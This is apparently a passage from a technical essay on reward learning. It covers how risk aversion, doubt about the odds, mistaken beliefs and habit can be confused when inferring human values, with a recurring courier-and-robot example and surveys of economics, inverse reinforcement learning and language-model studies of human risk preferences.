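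Economists met the same problem in the stock market. In commonly used postwar US data, shares returned about 2.3% a quarter and safe assets about 0.3%. One explanation is that investors are risk-averse and demand the difference as compensation for risk. In 2000 Thomas Tallarini showed that a model based on this explanation could fit both returns, but only with a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 or 75, depending on how consumption grows. A person with a coefficient of 50 would pay 8.7% of their wealth to avoid a coin flip that would win or lose them 10% of it. Robert Lucas objected in 2003 that nobody had found such high risk aversion in people's portfolios, insurance or wages.

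Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, proposed that the coefficient mostly measures something else, namely investors' doubts about their model of the economy. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture on the paper, gives the proof that the two readings are equivalent. Its core is an identity:

$$-\theta \log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-U/\theta}\right] = \min_{q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_q[U] + \theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right\}$$

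Here $U$ is the value of the future and $p$ is the investor's best model of it. The left side is entropic risk with $\beta = 1/\theta$, and it describes someone who trusts $p$ completely and dislikes risk. The right side describes someone with only mild risk aversion (a coefficient of 1) who doubts $p$ and plans for a worse model $q$. Hahami and colleagues used the same adversary's problem for reward models, but here the doubt is about the economy instead of the reward. The worst model reweights each outcome's probability under $p$ in proportion to $e^{-U/\theta}$, and substituting it into the right side gives the left side.

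Because the two investors make the same choices, those choices cannot show which reading is right. Barillas and colleagues instead ask whether the investor's doubt about the model would be reasonable. They consider a statistician who has 235 quarters of data and must decide whether the data came from the investor's best model or from the worst-case one. The statistician picks whichever model makes the data more probable. The detection-error probability is how often this test picks the wrong model, averaged over the case where the best model is true and the case where the worst-case model is true. At 50%, the statistician cannot tell the models apart. Near 0%, the statistician could quickly rule out the model the investor fears.

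QuantEcon converts these probabilities into the risk-aversion coefficients they can replace. The figures below assume that consumption follows a random walk, so each shock to it is permanent.

| Detection-error probability | Equivalent risk-aversion coefficient |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 23.0 |
| 10% | 34.4 |
| 5% | 43.9 |
| 1% | 61.7 |

An investor behaves like someone with a risk-aversion coefficient of 34 if a statistician would mistake the feared model for the true one one time in ten. For Tallarini's coefficient of 50, the probability of that mistake has to be about 3%. That is a less modest doubt, since the data already count quite heavily against the feared model. Barillas and colleagues claim only that plausible doubts bring the asset-pricing model close to the market figures, and the numbers support that claim.

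The two readings have very different practical consequences. With a detection-error probability of 10%, QuantEcon's investor would give up about 0.25% of consumption to remove the economy's ordinary ups and downs, and a further 8.7% to remove the doubt. A depot that wants to help a risk-averse courier should put the forklift on a timetable, but if the courier doubts the odds, showing them the forklift's log would be enough.

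The detection test also applies to the courier. The doubting courier fears that the yard is blocked on 62.5% of days, when the true figure is 10%. A test between these two figures would pick the wrong one about 16% of the time after three trips, and less than 3% of the time after ten. Doubt is therefore a believable explanation for a newcomer's caution, but a poor one if the courier has used the yard every day for a month and still treats it as worth 4.75.

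### Risk aversion mistaken for habit

Other parts of a human model can also hide aversion to risk or ambiguity. Gagne and Dayan found this when they reanalysed data from the two-step task, a standard psychological test of planning. In each of 200 rounds, a person picks one of two symbols. Each symbol leads to one of two further pairs of options with probability 70% and to the other pair with probability 30%. The person then picks an option from that pair and may get a reward. The chance of a reward drifts from round to round, so people never know it exactly. Gagne and Dayan used data from the 792 people, out of more than 2,000 in an earlier study, who had responded in every round.

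They fitted two models to each person. In one, the person chose by the average result, and in the other, by CVaR with a share estimated separately for each person. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the CVaR model averaged 368.8 and the plain-average model 371.5. The CVaR model did better for 40.2% of people, so the plain average still described most people better. But the improvement was substantial for many in the minority, and many of them seemed to look at less than the worst 20% of results.

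The plain-average model had assigned these cautious people lower learning rates, as though each new result hardly changed their minds, and more perseveration, the tendency to repeat the last choice whatever it is worth. Gagne and Dayan explain the mistake with a simulation. An agent picks option A for six rounds, so it knows A better than option B. Then A stops giving rewards. An agent that chooses by the average switches to B in round 10. Agents that look at the worst 60%, 30% and 10% switch in rounds 11, 12 and 13 respectively, because B's uncertainty counts against it. An observer who ignores this uncertainty mistakes the delay for slow learning or perseveration.

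Gagne and Dayan simulated cautious agents with no habits and fitted the plain-average model to them. The fitted model showed perseveration that the agents did not have, and learning rates that were too low. Caution does not explain everything, though, because removing perseveration from the CVaR model made it fit real people worse. The individual estimates are also rough. When they simulated people with known settings and tried to recover those settings, the rank correlation between the true and recovered shares was 0.71.

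The cautious participants may not have been risk-averse in the strict sense. The spread in the CVaR model is the person's uncertainty about the reward probabilities, so, as Gagne and Dayan note, it captures ambiguity as well as risk. They call it risk sensitivity only to match usage in finance and machine learning. The caution that was attributed to habit may therefore come largely from uncertainty about the reward probabilities.

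A reward learner could lose information through the same mistake. If the courier keeps using the main road for some days after a new yard opens, the delay could reflect how much the courier dislikes a route with unknown odds. A robot might instead put the delay down to habit and conclude that it is not evidence about the yard.

### Tests that separate the explanations

At least four explanations could account for the courier acting as though the yard were worth 4.75. The courier may dislike the yard, valuing it at 5.75 when clear and −4.25 when blocked, and have no aversion to risk. The courier may be averse to risk when the odds are known, may doubt the odds, or may firmly and wrongly believe that the yard is blocked on 62.5% of days. The table gives the value that each of these four possible couriers would put on four offers. The courier can take the side bet on a day off, so it does not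 offset a bad trip.

| The courier... | The yard as it is | Forklift on a timetable | Yard with trusted odds of 10% | Side bet that pays 10 if the yard is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dislikes the yard | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 1 |
| is averse to known odds | 4.75 | 10 | 4.75 | 0 |
| doubts the odds | 4.75 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| believes blockages are common | 4.75 | 10 | 10 | 6.25 |

The robot cannot tell these explanations apart by watching the courier use the yard as it is, however many trips it sees. It can use the timetable to identify a courier who dislikes the yard, and trusted odds to identify one who is averse to risk. It needs the side bet to distinguish doubt about the odds from a mistaken belief. A courier who believes that blockages are common is glad to bet on them, while one who doubts the odds is wary of the bet for fear that blockages are rare, much as Ellsberg's subjects avoided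 Urn 2 whichever colour paid.

Lotteries with stated odds and payoffs are the simplest way to measure risk aversion, because little else can explain the person's choice. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, call this the canonical setup. A questionnaire offers two random losses, and the person picks the one that seems less harmful. Because the losses are already in numbers, the learner does not have to infer what each outcome is worth. Cheng and colleagues have financial advice software in mind, where money is what the client cares about. The method works less well for a courier, because someone who is cautious with a week's wages may be relaxed about late parcels.

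Their more general method handles cases where the values are also unknown. Each candidate the learner considers combines a cost function with a risk measure and, in problems that unfold over time, a discount rate. The learner designs a situation by choosing how probable each outcome is under each action. The person picks the best action, and the learner lowers the probability of candidates that fit that choice badly. Cheng and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that any two different candidates lead to different choices in at least one situation. The learner therefore eventually finds the right candidate even with random questions, and in simulations it did so much faster with well-chosen ones.

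Offering the courier the side street is a well-chosen question because a single answer rules out one of the explanations. With the forklift on a timetable, a courier who values the yard at 10 takes it over the side street's sure 7, while one who values the yard at 4.75 takes the side street. Hundreds of trips between the yard and the main road would not rule out either explanation, since both couriers prefer the yard there.

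The proofs assume that the person accepts the probabilities in the question. A courier who suspects that the posted 10% is too low will answer like a risk-averse person, so the method will record risk aversion. The proofs also assume that the learner's list of candidates is finite and includes the right one.

*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests what happens when the answers are noisy or the right candidate is missing. Noise alone was manageable. The method provisionally identified the simulated agent's attitude to risk after about 100 rounds, even though the agent chose correctly only 60% of the time, which is not far from guessing. When the agent judged by the worst 5% of outcomes and that rule was not on the list of candidates, the method settled on the worst 10%. In another run, the true attitude was a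 mixture of risk measures missing from the list, and the probability the method assigned to a similar mixture rose to 1.

Those near misses are encouraging for prediction, but they create a problem for a cautious learner. A courier who judges by the worst 5% would reveal a value of 3.81 for the original yard. A robot that is certain the courier judges by the worst 10% adds back 5.27 and infers an average of 9.08 instead of 10. The error is small, but the robot assigns it no probability, so the robot's own penalty does not cover it.

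Repeated evidence can also separate the attitudes without special questions, because it should reduce doubt but leave risk aversion unchanged. Suppose the highest blockage rate the doubting courier takes seriously approaches 10%, with the gap shrinking in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trips.

| Trips the courier has made | Value to a courier who doubts the odds | Value to a courier averse to known odds |
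|---|---|---|
| as many as now | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 times as many | 7.38 | 4.75 |
| 16 times as many | 8.69 | 4.75 |
| 100 times as many | 9.48 | 4.75 |

A robot that watches for long enough could estimate both parts of the caution from how much of it fades, but only if the courier keeps going to the yard. If the side street is open from the start, the doubting courier takes the sure 7, learns nothing more about the forklift, and looks permanently risk-averse. A courier whose mistaken belief does not respond to evidence also looks permanently risk-averse.

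Some doubts also fade too slowly to help. QuantEcon notes that 235 quarters of data are not enough to settle the investor's doubts, because the feared model differs from the best one only in average growth, which is hard to estimate precisely. With a detection-error probability of 10%, the feared growth rate is about 0.41% a quarter instead of 0.50%. After 60 years, consumption would be about 18% lower, but ordinary variation hides the difference in any one quarter. The courier's doubts about everyday blockages should disappear within weeks, but doubts about an accident that might happen once in ten years could last longer than the courier's career.

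### What stays out of reach

Even the best of these tests relies on something the observer already knows, because choices alone provide too little information. Rawat and Rust explain that a person's choices result from their values, their beliefs about what will happen, and how much they care about the future. With 10 situations and 2 actions in each, the choice probabilities supply only 10 numbers, while by Rawat and Rust's count, what produced them contains 211. Collecting more trips makes the 10 numbers more precise but does not add any new ones.

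Economists usually fill the gap by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true frequencies. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. For the courier, it rules out doubt and mistaken belief in advance, so any caution that comes from them is attributed to risk aversion or dislike of the yard. Researchers can also assume what people want and infer their beliefs. In a 2025 study of professional tennis, researchers could safely assume that the server wants to win the game, so they were able to work out what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances.

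A second environment adds information here too, and Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. But such proofs assume that the person's beliefs are known and that the person maximises an average, so they do not apply directly to a courier who may be averse to risk, unsure of the odds, or both.

It is common and convenient to fix the value of one action in every situation, as the courier example does by setting the main road to 0, but researchers disagree about how much harm this does. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the assumption as a normalization that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust say it is far from innocuous, because a wrong value can fit the observed choices perfectly and still give wrong predictions in a new environment.

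Their warning matters more for a robot that has to act. Suppose the main road is worth 0 in the morning but −3 in the afternoon rush. The courier's preference for the yard is 3 units stronger in the afternoon. A robot that fixes the main road's value at 0 all day will conclude that the yard itself improves in the afternoon. This does no harm while the robot only picks routes. If the depot also lets it schedule trips, it will move them to the afternoon for no good reason.

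Even the randomness in people's choices has two standard explanations, and Kang shows that they predict identical data. In the economics account, people always take the option that is best for them at that moment, but passing influences that the observer cannot see affect which one it is. In the machine-learning account, people deliberately randomise because the model rewards them for variety. The original courier takes the main road on 28% of trips, perhaps because the load is heavy on those days or perhaps because the courier likes a change. The route record would look the same either way.

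*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, also warns that if the data omit something that affected a choice, the learned reward can include the person's beliefs or constraints. For instance, a robot whose data omit the forklift driver's shifts might learn that the courier dislikes Tuesdays. The review also stresses that two models with the same equations need not justify the same conclusions about people. For example, Singh and colleagues' set of distributions can predict a driver's behaviour well without revealing why the driver is cautious.

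A robot may have to act before anyone has settled whose caution it is. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest a way to measure how much the ambiguity matters for a particular decision. They start from the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the evidence. For each possible action, they find the largest loss it could cause under any reward function in the set, compared with the best action under that same function. They recommend the action whose largest loss is smallest, and use the size of that loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is.

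The same reasoning applies to explanations of the courier's caution. While the yard stays as it is, the measure is 0, because the courier would make the same choice under all four explanations. Suppose instead that the depot posts odds that everyone trusts, and the side street is open. The yard is then worth 4.75 to the courier under two of the explanations and 10 under the other two. Taking the yard could fall short of the side street's sure 7 by up to 2.25, while taking the side street could be worse than the yard by up to 3. If the robot must commit to one route, it should take the yard, and the measure is 2.25.

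A robot that looked only at the lowest value the yard might have would choose the side street instead. It would guard against the chance that the courier is risk-averse but ignore what the courier loses if that is wrong. Lazzati and Metelli's rule treats the two errors alike, but it does not account for how probable each explanation is. If the courier has already turned down several fair lotteries with stated odds, risk aversion is the more likely explanation, and the side street may well be the better choice.

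## When the learner reads its own caution into the human

In every explanation so far, the caution in the courier's choices came from the courier. A learner can also assume that the courier shares its own uncertainty, and interpret every choice on that basis. One group of methods does this by design, so it is possible to calculate how far off the inferred values will be. To simplify the calculation, suppose for now that the courier chooses by averages, so there is no human penalty to find and the revealed value of the shortcut is 10.

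### A human model that contains the learner's penalty

Offline IRL learns from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything out in the real world. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Offline ML-IRL, where ML stands for maximum likelihood. The learner has expert demonstrations and a separate, mixed collection of transitions, each recording a situation, an action and what happened next. It first trains a world model on the transitions to predict what each action leads to. Then it searches for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable.

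The search has two levels:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_\theta(s_t,a_t) - u(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right)\right]$$

The second line gives the predicted behaviour of someone with the candidate reward function $r_\theta$ in the world model $\hat{P}$. The first line selects the candidate whose predicted behaviour best fits the demonstrator's actual choices. The factor $\gamma$ makes later steps count for less, and $\mathcal{H}$ rewards variety, which produces the same kind of noisy choices as the usual human model. The penalty $u$, which Zeng and colleagues write as an added negative term, grows with the learner's uncertainty about what an action leads to. Since the second line is the human model, the method assumes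 that the demonstrator tends to avoid actions whose outcomes the learner's world model predicts poorly.

The penalty is useful in practice because a world model is unreliable where the recordings are sparse, and a policy trained inside it can exploit errors that look profitable. Errors in predicting what an action leads to also distort the reward that the learner infers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general method of subtracting a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the reward, so that the planner does not pursue gains that exist only in the model. This is common practice when an agent plans for itself, but Offline ML-IRL includes the same penalty in its model of the human.

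The penalty may not measure only ignorance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that such penalties typically measure how much several world models disagree, which reflects a lack of data. Zeng and colleagues give the example of the largest spread of outcomes that any one of their models predicts, which they class as aleatoric uncertainty. In a noisy environment, this spread would include ordinary outcome risk, such as the risk from the forklift.

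Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with three sets of transitions for each. It earned the highest average reward in six of the nine settings, often by a wide margin. With the best transitions for the HalfCheetah robot, it scored 11,231, against 4,472 for the best rival and 12,175 for the expert. It never came first on the Hopper robot. Two of those results were near-ties, but in the third it scored 2,453, the lowest of the four methods, against 3,073 for the best.

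They also prove that the transitions need only cover the situations and actions that the demonstrator visits, because the error in the likelihood depends on how wrong the world model is there. With enough such data, the learned reward function predicts the demonstrator's behaviour almost as well as the best candidate could. The guarantee covers only prediction, so the learned reward may still differ from what the demonstrator values. The best candidate in the comparison also has the penalty in its human model.

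### Where the penalty goes

Suppose the demonstrator does not share the learner's doubts. During training, the learner compares the demonstrator's behaviour with the simulated policy's. It raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator does more often than the policy does, and lowers it for whatever the demonstrator does less often. If the penalty keeps the simulated courier out of a yard that the real courier uses, the yard's reward rises until both use it equally often.

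For a single choice, the real courier picks option $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\tau}$, while the human model predicts a probability proportional to $e^{(\hat{r}(a) - u(a))/\tau}$. The two match when

$$\hat{r}(a) = r(a) + u(a)$$

apart from a constant that is the same for every option. The inferred reward is therefore too high by the size of the penalty. The same reward also fits behaviour over many steps if the world model is accurate, because $\hat{r} - u$ then equals $r$ at every step. The reward function has to be flexible enough to take this shape, and Zeng and colleagues use a neural network. They do not discuss the side effect, but it follows from their objective. If the learner were equally unsure about every option, the penalty would be part of the constant and do no harm.

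This applies to the courier only if the robot is uncertain about the yard. So far, the standard deviation of 4 has described the robot's uncertainty about what the courier values. Suppose it instead describes uncertainty about how trips through the yard usually turn out, which the courier knows from experience. The penalty is still 7.02. The robot sees the courier treat the shortcut as worth 10, assumes the courier has already subtracted 7.02 for doubt, and infers a value of 17.02.

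What happens next depends on how the robot plans. The table compares three robots that have the inflated value with one that has the correct value of 10 and subtracts its own penalty once.

| Robot's uncertainty about the yard | Correct value, one penalty | Inflated value, no penalty | Inflated value, one penalty | Inflated value, two penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 17.02 | 17.02 | 17.02 |
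| 4 (where it learned) | 2.98 | 17.02 | 10.00 | 2.98 |
| 8 | −4.04 | 17.02 | 2.98 | −11.06 |

With one penalty, the robot again values the shortcut at 10 in the yard where it learned, and it acts as the courier does. A wrong human penalty cancels in the same way while the surroundings stay the same. This is the right result for pure imitation. But the designer, who sees a penalty in the planner, may believe that the robot is cautious about the yard, when the inflated reward has cancelled all of that caution. If the robot later learns the yard well and keeps the old reward, its penalty disappears and it values the shortcut at 17.02. It would then turn down a sure 15 for a shortcut worth 10.

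The last column describes a robot that subtracts the penalty once because it believes the courier is cautious and again because it is cautious itself. Where it learned, its score is 2.98, the same as a correctly informed cautious robot's, so testing it there would not reveal the double penalty. In a yard with twice the uncertainty, the penalty is 14.04. The robot subtracts it twice from 17.02 and gets −11.1, while a single penalty on the correct value would give −4.0. Both robots stay on the main road there. When the uncertainty is between about 4.85 and 5.70, only the correctly informed robot takes the shortcut.

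The method's assumption would be right for a demonstrator who is as unsure of the yard as the robot, and as cautious about it. A newcomer might fit this description. Someone who has driven the route for years would match the robot only by coincidence, because the robot's uncertainty depends on which trips it happened to record.

The coverage condition limits the error. If the transitions cover the demonstrator's usual routes well and the penalty measures ignorance, both the penalty and the inflation will be small on those routes. The errors will be larger on options the demonstrator avoided, where the learner can attribute the avoidance to doubt and miss a real hazard.

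The mistake can look like a successful correction. The original, risk-averse courier has a revealed value of 4.73. Adding 7.02 gives 11.75, which is closer to the true average of 10. But the 7.02 has nothing to do with the courier's dislike of risk. As the robot records more trips and infers the reward again, the added amount shrinks and the estimate falls back towards 4.73.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a learned reward works on other data by using the reward learned from the best transitions to label a different collection, then training a new policy on the labels. The results were similar to before. However, they trained the policy with MOPO, a planning method that subtracts the same kind of penalty, which would have cancelled much of any inflation. A more revealing test would keep the demonstrations fixed and infer the reward several times, each time from a different collection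 of transitions. If the inferred reward of an action rises when the transitions provide less information about it, the reward includes the learner's uncertainty, since the demonstrator's values haven't changed.

### A successor that can record ignorance as dislike

*BiCQL-ML* (Park, 2025) estimates a Q-value for each action instead of using a world model and a simulated policy. An action's Q-value is the total reward expected from taking it and choosing well afterwards. The learner uses conservative Q-learning, which lowers the values of actions that are rare or absent in the recordings and raises the values of common ones. It then fits each action's reward to its Q-value minus the discounted value of the situation that follows, and repeats both steps.

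Here the penalty can lower the learned reward instead of raising it. Offline ML-IRL includes the penalty in its human model, so the reward rises to compensate. BiCQL-ML fits the reward to Q-values that the penalty has already lowered, so the reward of a rarely recorded action can fall. If the full penalty of 7.02 passed into the reward, the robot would record the shortcut as worth 2.98, as though the courier liked it only mildly. A cautious planner would then subtract 7.02 again and get −4.04.

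How much of the penalty passes into the reward depends on the recordings. Park's penalty has the same formula as the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions, so a maximum-likelihood learner should lower the values of rare actions to some extent anyway. In a simple version with a separate value for each action, the penalty stops lowering the values of recorded actions when the predicted frequencies match the recorded ones. It never stops lowering the value of an action that is missing from the recordings, whether the demonstrator rejected that action or never had the chance to take it.

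*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) makes this confusion explicit for a group of related planning methods by showing that their caution is equivalent to giving every action outside the data the lowest possible reward. This puts all of the agent's ignorance in the reward function. For an agent that only plans, this is a harmless way to describe its behaviour. But a reward learner's output is supposed to describe a person, so the same step represents actions missing from the recordings as actions the person dislikes.

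Park tested the learned rewards by using them to train new agents in a simulator, with an ordinary planning method that has no such penalty. With a single demonstration, BiCQL-ML did better than three older imitation methods on three of four simulated robots, and ValueDICE, one of the older methods, did slightly better on the fourth. With ten demonstrations, BiCQL-ML matched or beat all three. Park did not compare it with Offline ML-IRL. Because the new agents were trained without the penalty, these results are better evidence than Zeng and colleagues' transfer test that a learned reward can work without it. But an agent can score well if the reward favours the right behaviour, even if the reward is wrong about how much better that behaviour is.

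### Estimating what the demonstrator believes

The direct remedy is to stop assuming that the demonstrator's picture of the world is as uncertain as the learner's. All four researchers behind Offline ML-IRL, which first appeared in 2023, also worked on a method that does this. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the reward together with the demonstrator's own beliefs about what each action leads to. Their learner maximises

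$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \hat{\pi}(a \mid s;\theta) + \lambda \log \hat{P}_\theta(s' \mid s,a)\right]$$

where $\theta$ now covers both the reward and the beliefs. The first term favours combinations that explain the demonstrator's choices. The second favours beliefs that agree with what actually happened next, $s'$. The designer uses $\lambda$ to state how accurate the demonstrator's beliefs probably are.

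For an experienced courier, $\lambda$ should be large. The robot must then attribute beliefs to the courier that match the recorded trips, with no penalty for doubt, and if those trips are representative, it infers a value of about 10. With a small $\lambda$, the robot could also explain the courier's frequent use of the yard as excessive optimism about it. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward and falsely optimistic beliefs are hard to tell apart, and that their prior helps only to some extent.

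They illustrate this in a grid of 25 cells, where the demonstrator walks from one corner to the opposite corner, the only cell with a reward. All versions of the learner gave that corner the highest reward. With $\lambda$ = 0.001, the learner also gave high rewards to cells far from the goal, and the beliefs it estimated allowed illegal diagonal moves that tended to point towards the goal. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 10, it made fewer illegal moves and concentrated the reward near the corner. The comparison learner, which fixed its world model first, had no penalty for uncertainty, so the experiment does not measure the inflation that such a penalty causes.

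Wei and colleagues tested two versions of their method on the same nine settings that Zeng and colleagues used. At least one version beat the other methods in six settings and came very close to the best in two more. In the ninth, HalfCheetah with a collection of transitions that covered the expert's routes poorly, Offline ML-IRL was clearly better. Wei and colleagues suspect that their method was too conservative there.

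That is surprising for a method without a penalty, but their analysis explains it. When $\lambda$ is large, the learner plans against the worst version of the world consistent with the recordings. The estimated beliefs are accurate where there is data and pessimistic elsewhere. Some of this pessimism is a fair inference, because a demonstrator who stays away from a place probably expects little from it. But those beliefs are supposed to belong to a well-informed demonstrator, who has no reason to expect the worst of a yard just because the robot has no recordings of it. So the learner can still attribute its own caution to the human, this time as a belief. The practical advantage is that the designer has to state an assumption about the demonstrator's knowledge, which someone can check by asking the courier about the yard.

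### Language models as human models

A learner can use a language model instead of an equation to predict what a person would choose. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared such predictions with the choices of real people. They used surveys from four cities in which people chose between lotteries, and prompted two OpenAI models, ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini, to answer as the respondents. The prompts gave each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city. The team ran each choice three times and used the majority answer.

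They summarised attitudes to risk with a coefficient $r$ in the utility function $x^{1-r}/(1-r)$, where 0 means risk-neutral and higher values mean more risk-averse.

| City | People | Coefficient from real choices | ChatGPT 4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

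The models predicted too much risk aversion in seven of the eight cases. The exception, o1-mini in Hong Kong, goes against the paper's general statement that both models were more risk-averse than people, and Hong Kong was by far the largest sample. Some of the errors are large. One Sydney lottery paid 20 or 0.5 with equal probability. Someone with a coefficient of 0.420 would accept a sure 7.3 in its place, while someone with ChatGPT 4o's 1.387 would accept 1.7.

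A robot that used ChatGPT 4o to interpret the risk-averse courier would probably make the same kind of error as Offline ML-IRL. It would overestimate the courier's fear of risk, overcorrect for it, and infer too high a value for the shortcut.

The cause could be the prompt's wording, which told the models to compare expected income with potential risks and may have encouraged caution. Prompts in Chinese, the language closer to everyday life in Hong Kong and Nanjing, moved all four estimates further from the real ones. For ChatGPT 4o in Nanjing, the coefficient rose from 0.357 to 0.951. The simulated attitudes were also distributed similarly in every city, while real people's attitudes varied more, so the models may have been simulating the same generic cautious person everywhere.

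### Projection or plain error

A more interesting possibility is projection, in which a model's own attitude to risk shapes its predictions about people. Song and colleagues did not ask the models to choose for themselves, so their results cannot show whether this happens. Other studies have measured the models' own attitudes.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people a betting task with known odds. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more risk-averse than people, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were less risk-averse. GPT-4o's behavior is consistent with projection, since it is cautious itself and predicts too much caution in others. But o4-mini bet about 90% of its points whatever the odds, and the older o1-mini predicted too much caution in three of the four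 cities. If these two models have similar attitudes to risk, which neither study tested, that counts against projection.

A model must also have a stable attitude to risk before it can project that attitude onto people. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 100 people on tasks about flying a drone, assessing patients and investing money. They asked separately how risky a situation seemed and what to do about it, so that they could distinguish a model that misjudged the danger from one that disliked it. Five of the six models kept almost the same ranking from boldest to most cautious across all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than people's, so models that projected their own attitudes would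 underestimate how much people differ.

Many recent models have little caution of their own to read into people. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people, and found that models trained for mathematical reasoning made nearly risk-neutral choices. The order and wording of the options easily swayed conversational models. Neither group closely resembled people. However, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

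If a risk-neutral model projects its own attitude toward risk onto people, it will predict too little caution. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) report an error that may be of this kind in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, which tested GPT-4o among other models. The same model can therefore appear to overestimate people's caution in one study and their rationality in another, which is hard to explain by a single fixed attitude. This matters for the courier's robot, which will infer too low a value for the shortcut if its human model has too little caution, and too high a value if it has too much.

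*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026), from the research group Rethink Priorities, is the closest thing to a direct comparison. Nine models chose between a gamble with an average payoff of 10 tokens and a sure amount that varied. Each model chose both for itself and for a human whose preferences it had to estimate. The table gives the sure amount at which six of the models switched away from the gamble. Because the sure amounts rose in steps, a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5.

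| Model | Choosing for itself | Choosing for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The other three models, like GPT-5.6 Sol, made no clear distinction. Simple projection cannot explain these results, because seven of the nine models scored between 9.50 and 9.64 for themselves but between 7.76 and 9.50 when they chose for a person. Kimi K3 is almost risk-neutral with its own tokens but attributes considerable caution to people, or at least acts as though it does.

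That qualification is needed because the experiment mixes two kinds of caution that a reward learner has to keep apart. A model that switches early for a person may expect the person to be risk-averse. It may also be taking extra care with somebody else's tokens, as people often do, according to research that Mikaelson and colleagues cite. The score of 7.76 could be a human penalty, a learner's penalty or some of each. To help separate them, the experimenters could ask the model which option the person would pick, with nothing depending on the answer. They would also need real people's choices on the same gambles to see whether the predicted caution is too high or too low.

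Even a perfect match between a model's own choices and its predictions of human choices would not prove projection, because the model may have learned its caution from people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports a similar effect with preferences for invented currencies. Language models were shown people choosing 28 units of one currency over 26 of another. The larger number is enough to explain that choice, but ChatGPT-4o inferred every time that people preferred the currency itself, and the models then favoured that currency in their own decisions.

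To establish projection, an experimenter has to change the model's attitude and see whether its predictions shift the same way. Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, did something similar with everyday dilemmas. They told each of four models that it had chosen one of two options, then asked what share of the public would agree. Claude 3 Opus estimated that 60% of people would rather write a term paper alone when the model was told it had chosen to work alone, and 40% when it was told it had chosen group work. Each model showed this effect in three of four stories, though it was usually weaker than in people. These are old models, and none of the stories involved gambles.

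For risk, the experimenter could train copies of one model to be bolder or more timid on one set of lotteries, and then have every copy predict the choices of the same people on another set. If $m$ is the penalty that a copy applies to its own gambles and $\hat{h}$ is the penalty it predicts for people, the results would give the line

$$\hat{h} = a + b\,m$$

A slope $b$ clearly above zero would show projection. If $b$ is zero and the predictions are still wrong, the error has another source, such as a stereotype or the prompt. The slope should shrink as the model is given more of a particular person's choices, unless the model doesn't use them.

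The distinction affects how a designer can repair the human model. If $b$ is zero, the designer can compare the predictions with a few hundred real choices and derive a correction that should stay valid however cautious the model itself is. With projection, the correction goes out of date whenever the developer changes the model's own attitude to risk. Figures from Li and colleagues and Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol would be enough to make the correction out of date.

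## When the mix-up hides a real danger

Most of the mistakes so far have delayed the courier. But people sometimes avoid a place because they know it is dangerous, and a robot that attributes this to timidity can drive into the danger. Suppose there is an uncovered drain just inside the yard, which the courier can see but the robot's sensors can't detect. The courier stays on the main road. If the robot already believes the courier is timid, it can explain that choice without the drain, so it has little reason to look for another explanation.

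### Explaining away the hazard

When either of two causes could explain an observation, evidence for one weakens the case for the other. Statisticians call this explaining away. Here the two causes are a hazard in the yard and a timid courier.

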